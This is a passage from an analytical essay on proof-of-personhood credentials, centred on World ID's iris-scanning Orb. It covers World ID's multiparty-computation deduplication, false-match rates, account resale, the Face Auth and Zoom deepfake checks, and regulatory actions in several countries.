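Buterin accepts that this is hard to achieve in practice. One reason is that the price rises this steeply only if the attacker has to acquire every identity personally. An attacker who pays 1,000 people $20 each for one identity spends $20,000, and the cost per identity stays at $20. The operators on Idena collected accounts in much this way. Pluralistic identity works well against coercion, but it does little to stop people from willingly renting out their identities.

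### What users want and what exists

In another paper titled *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) reviewed existing verification systems and then interviewed 23 people online, asking them to think aloud as they sketched their own designs. Participants were skeptical, partly because a new technology might carry unknown risks. Their preferences depended on what data they would have to give, who issued the credential and what it was for, such as banking or health care.

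Participants proposed regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of issuers. These ideas conflict with some privacy aims of the 2024 proposal, since regular biometric checks may require issuers to keep more data about each person. Interviews with 23 people can reveal such concerns but not how common they are.

Some early versions already exist. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the government of British Columbia was issuing a similar credential. ZKPassport lets people prove that they hold a valid passport without revealing its details, and it works with passports from more than 120 countries. IPTF reports that the blockchain project Aztec used ZKPassport in a token sale. IPTF also lists Anon Aadhaar, a similar tool for India's national ID. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a working demonstration of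 another system, First Person Credentials. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) have begun to develop a formal basis for such systems in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*.

Governments are also introducing ordinary digital ID. Slides from Blockchain Commons (2025) mention a Swiss referendum in favor of a national electronic ID and experiments with state-endorsed identity in Utah. A digital ID normally shows who someone is, so it would need service-specific pseudonyms to serve as a personhood credential.

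Credentials based on passports may also let a dual citizen enroll twice and prevent a stateless person from enrolling at all. World ID scans people's irises instead of requiring documents.

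## Does World ID's iris scan provide a credible proof?

World, the project behind World ID, credits its original concept to Max Novendstern, Alex Blania and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Blania runs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the system. The project launched as Worldcoin in July 2023. According to Fortune (2025), people who let World scan their eyes receive a cryptocurrency called WLD, which World at first kept out of the United States because of regulatory concerns.

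The iris scan makes getting a second identity much harder than passing a second CAPTCHA, but it does less to stop people from enrolling and then handing their account to someone else.

Some World ID checks do not involve the iris. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels: a selfie, a government ID and an in-person scan. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it requires. A site that accepts selfies gets much weaker evidence than one that requires the in-person scan, for the same reasons that any selfie check is weak.

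### From the Orb to the phone

The scanner, called the Orb, is a camera roughly the size of a football. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, described how World checks for duplicates. Some of them worked for World's own foundation. Enrollment goes roughly as follows:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and irises and checks that a live person is present.
2. It turns each iris picture into an iris code of 12,800 bits, with a mask that marks any bits hidden by eyelashes or other obstructions.
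3. The system compares the new codes with all earlier ones. For each pair, it takes the bits visible in both pictures and works out what fraction of them disagree. If the fraction is below a set threshold, it treats the two codes as coming from the same eye.
4. If nothing matches, the system stores the new codes and the person's phone receives a World ID, which gives each website a service-specific pseudonym.

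The threshold is needed because two pictures of the same eye never produce exactly the same code. The system also tries each code at 31 slightly different rotations to allow for a tilted head.

A single server holding everyone's iris codes would be an obvious target for thieves. World therefore splits each code between several organizations, which compare the codes using secure multiparty computation, a way to calculate with data that none of the participants can see. For example, the number 1 can be split into 20,000, 50,000 and 61,073, which add up to 131,073 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 65,536. Each number alone looks random. In the baseline protocol that Bloemen and colleagues used, each of three parties holds two of the three numbers, so any two parties could recover the code together.

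To compare codes in this form, the system writes each visible bit as 1 or −1 and each hidden bit as 0. It multiplies the two codes position by position and adds the results. Each agreement adds 1 to the total and each disagreement subtracts 1, so with 10,000 visible bits and 3,000 disagreements the total is 4,000. The parties can calculate this total from their pieces and reveal only whether the newcomer matched anyone. For a database of a million codes, this method cut the data they had to exchange from about 3 GB to 2 MB.

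The protocol assumes that most parties are honest and that all of them follow the instructions. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the operators as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a center at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs a node, which makes collusion less likely than if World ran every node itself. The security firm Least Authority's *World* (2024) records two audits of the code that year, the second after World had moved from two nodes to three. Such audits can find mistakes in the code but cannot show whether two operators are secretly pooling their data.

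The photographs go to the user's phone. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) explains that they travel in an encrypted package through a server that cannot open it. According to an older version of the project's white paper, hosted by WorldDAO, the Orb and the server then delete their copies.

World ID's nodes together hold a database that can reveal whether a given eye has enrolled. Nusca (2026) reported in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, a Fortune newsletter, that the system does not create a central database of individuals, which is fair only with regard to names and photographs.

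### Telling millions of eyes apart

World has to compare each newcomer's iris scan with those of everyone who has enrolled, whereas a phone that unlocks with a face scan compares the face with one stored template. Each comparison is another chance of a false match. If *N* people have enrolled and the false-match rate is *f* per comparison, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᴺ*, which is close to *N* × *f* when *N* × *f* is small.

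With 20 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in 10 billion per comparison, a newcomer has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrongly rejected. Enrolling those 20 million people one after another would have produced about 20,000 wrongful rejections. With 8 billion people enrolled, the system would wrongly reject more than half of newcomers at the same false match rate.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but lets more people enroll twice, because a poor picture of an eye may no longer match an earlier picture of the same eye. *Empirical Assessment of End-to-End Iris Recognition System Capacity* (2023) recommends adjusting the threshold to the size of the population.

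Irises are better suited to this than most body parts. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) calculates that even if a system accepts matches in which 30% of the bits disagree, the chance of a false match is below one in a billion. But once 20 million people have enrolled, a rate of one in a billion would wrongly reject 1 in 50 newcomers, so World needs a considerably lower rate. The same paper discusses a NIST test that compared 315,000 iris images with 3.9 million from a separate population. Those 1.2 trillion comparisons are enough to measure a rate of one in 10 billion, which would produce about 120 false matches.

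World's false-match rate is hard to judge without knowing what counts as one comparison. Bloemen and colleagues planned for tens of millions of iris codes. The system checks both eyes at 31 rotations, or 62 comparisons for each enrolled person. If a rate of one in 10 billion applied to each of these comparisons instead of to each person, and any match led to rejection, a newcomer's chance of being wrongly rejected could be as high as 1 in 8 with 20 million people enrolled. The true figure would be lower because neighboring rotations produce similar results.

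Even perfect matching would not guarantee one World ID per person. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a "snapshot race", in which someone starts two enrollments at almost the same moment. Both checks correctly find no earlier match, and if the system then completes both enrollments, the person has two credentials. A system can prevent this by repeating the check whenever the database has changed. Wang and colleagues could not tell from World's published protocol whether World's system does this, and they did not test the live system, so the weakness is unconfirmed.

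### What a second World ID costs

Whether World ID meets the separating condition depends on how hard it is to get a second ID. An impostor needs another person's eyes, an Orb that accepts a fake eye or has been tampered with, or an account that someone else is willing to give up.

Buterin considered all of these in his 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* He warned that attackers might 3D-print fake people that could pass the scan, and that a manufacturer could hide a back door in the Orb even if its software were perfect. Either would be much worse than a trade in accounts, because once an attacker had paid for a reliable method, reusing it would cost little. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US defense research center, also lists compromised Orbs as a risk and warns that fake World IDs could let large numbers of bots pose as people.

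The best-documented problem is that people can sell their World IDs. In May 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World was not available, were buying scans of people in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. World told The Block that some people had accepted payment to enroll and have the World ID delivered to someone else's app. It put the number at "a few hundred instances", out of more than 1.7 million sign-ups at the time. The true number may have been higher, because World could count only the cases it had identified and buyers had reason to hide.

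The trade did not end there. The Defiant later reported that authorities in Singapore were investigating seven people suspected of selling Worldcoin accounts.

At $30 per account, the spammer who gains 5 cents per site would need to use each World ID on more than 600 sites to profit. But the tokens World paid people to enroll honestly also gave others a separate reason to cheat. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin project incentivizes a black market for biometric data*, a World ID then came with about $20 in WLD. A buyer who expected the token to rise or more payouts to follow might have been willing to pay $30. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that reportedly stole tokens.

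World's main response to account trading was Face Auth, which it began testing in September 2024. The user takes a live selfie, and the phone compares it with the face picture the Orb took. Someone who bought a World ID should fail the check because the picture shows the seller.

The selfie check helps only when a service requests it. Even then, a seller who stays in touch with the buyer can take a selfie whenever one is needed, much as Idena's members kept solving puzzles for their operators. But arranging a selfie for every login takes far more work than buying an account once, so frequent checks should make large collections of accounts hard to run.

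The check also runs on a phone that the buyer may control and try to tamper with. Wang and colleagues describe draft designs in which a protected part of a cloud server would do the matching instead. That would make tampering harder, but the images would have to leave the phone, which the current design avoids.

### Zoom calls, banks and AI agents

World now presents itself more as a defense against bots and deepfakes than as a cryptocurrency project. FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026) reports that on October 18, 2026, World announced a package for banks and other financial firms that combines the World ID app, a check for Zoom calls and AgentKit. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the aim as helping businesses find out whether an AI agent represents an actual person.

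Zoom (2026) had announced the partnership in April, citing a Deloitte estimate that AI-enabled fraud in the United States could reach $40 billion a year by 2027. World gives the example of the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. The price of a World ID would be negligible to a fraudster who stood to gain that much.

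The Zoom product therefore checks the person's face as well as their account. Torpey (2026) described in the Gizmodo article *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* how it compares the Orb's face picture, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the person's video. A fraudster could enroll honestly and get a badge with his own face, but the match should fail if he covers that face with a deepfake of the finance director.

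One check keeps the badge active on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who takes over the account during that time may get the badge too. The match shows only that the person on camera is the one who enrolled. It does not supply their name, so the employer still has to connect the World ID to the right employee.

World named Bain Capital, Pantera Capital, VanEck Funds and two other firms as early partners and offered to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey found that some of these partners, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token, WLD. Bain Capital Crypto took part in a $135 million sale in May 2025 and a $52.5 million sale led by Pantera in July 2026. These firms may think the product is good, but they also gain if its adoption raises the price of WLD, which was about 95% below its peak. Torpey noted that World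 had not named any bank as a customer. The launch is therefore weak evidence that companies with no stake in the project want the product.

Employees may also find it hard to refuse an office Orb scan that their employer wants, even if the law treats it as voluntary. Regulators had already spent three years arguing with World about what makes consent to a scan valid.

### Payment, consent and deletion

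In April 2022, when World was still testing its Orbs, *MIT Technology Review* reporters Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi investigated its early recruitment. They found that World's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. Guo later asked whether World had deleted the data from the test phase and whether it still used stored biometric data to train AI models. According to The Conversation, World had not clarified either point by its 2023 launch.

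Several authorities objected to the payments in particular:

- **Kenya:** The government ordered World to stop scanning in August 2023. In May 2025, the High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used WLD to induce people to consent.
- **Brazil:** The data protection authority barred World from paying for scans in January 2025. A parliamentary commission extended its own investigation that September, Biometric Update reported.
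- **The Philippines:** In October 2025, the National Privacy Commission ordered World to stop, having concluded that the tokens were an "undue influence" that made consent invalid.

World reported that at least 400,000 people in São Paulo had their irises scanned between November 2024 and February 2025. For *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025), Global Voices interviewed a mother and son who took part because they were interested in cryptocurrency. The son was not worried by the scan because banks and phones already use face and iris recognition. Some participants evidently made a considered choice, and payment alone does not prove otherwise. The regulators worry that someone who badly needs the money may accept without weighing what they are giving up. EPIC, a US privacy group, makes the same objection to paying for scans.

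Other authorities asked whether World needed the data and had protected it properly. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner raided six Orb sites in January 2024 and in May ordered the project to stop, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Spain blocked the scans in March 2024. The Next Web (2026) reports that in December 2024 Bavaria's regulator ordered World to delete iris data, and that in February 2026 Spain's regulator issued a formal warning over violations of EU data protection law and inadequate risk assessments.

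Biometric Update still lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the places with bans or enforcement action against the project. These measures range from a warning to an outright halt, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how serious any one finding was.

World replies that it designed the system so that nobody needs to trust it with their pictures. Damien Kieran, chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, told The Straits Times (*Queues spotted in S’pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*) that the Orb deletes face and iris scans as soon as it verifies the person. The company's product chief, Tiago Sada, points out that the code is open source and outsiders can audit it. This is better than a promise alone, but public code does not show what software a particular Orb is running.

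According to Biometric Update, World moved its iris codes into the split database in May 2024 and deleted the old system along with any codes in it. World maintains that codes split between several organizations are anonymous, but whether they are still personal data is an open question. If regulators decide they are, people can demand deletion. That conflicts with the system's purpose, because it can't recognize someone whose code has been deleted, and they could enroll again.

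Under the older white paper, World resolved this conflict by keeping the code permanently, even if the user asked for its deletion. This protects uniqueness but puts users at risk, because they can't change their irises as they would a stolen password. If two node operators pooled their data, or a future attack exposed it, everyone affected would be identifiable by their eyes for life.

### Who can enroll, and the alternatives

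World ID is useful only to people who can get to an Orb. World launched in the United States in 2025 with scanners in six cities. People elsewhere had to travel, and residents of Hong Kong had no legal way to be scanned there.

Some people who reach an Orb may still fail. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate and that alcohol, which dilates the pupils, may cause false rejections. Someone rejected after drinking can try again the next day, but someone with a damaged iris, or whose code matches a stranger's, may have no other way to pass, because a lower level of World ID helps only at services that accept it.

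Buterin's essay compared special scanners such as the Orb with phone cameras and with vouching by other people. He thought phone cameras would reach the most people but would be the easiest to fool and less private than special scanners. The main weakness of the scanners was that everyone had to trust whoever built them. Vouching does not depend on one manufacturer, but it has the weaknesses in privacy and inclusion that Ford had pointed out.

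He suggested reducing that trust by having several manufacturers, regular audits and limits on how many identities each could create. He also proposed letting people who had sold their ID enroll again and cancel the old one, so that buyers could not be sure an ID would keep working. For the longer term, he favored combining all three methods, perhaps starting with biometrics and relying more on social connections as those networks grew.
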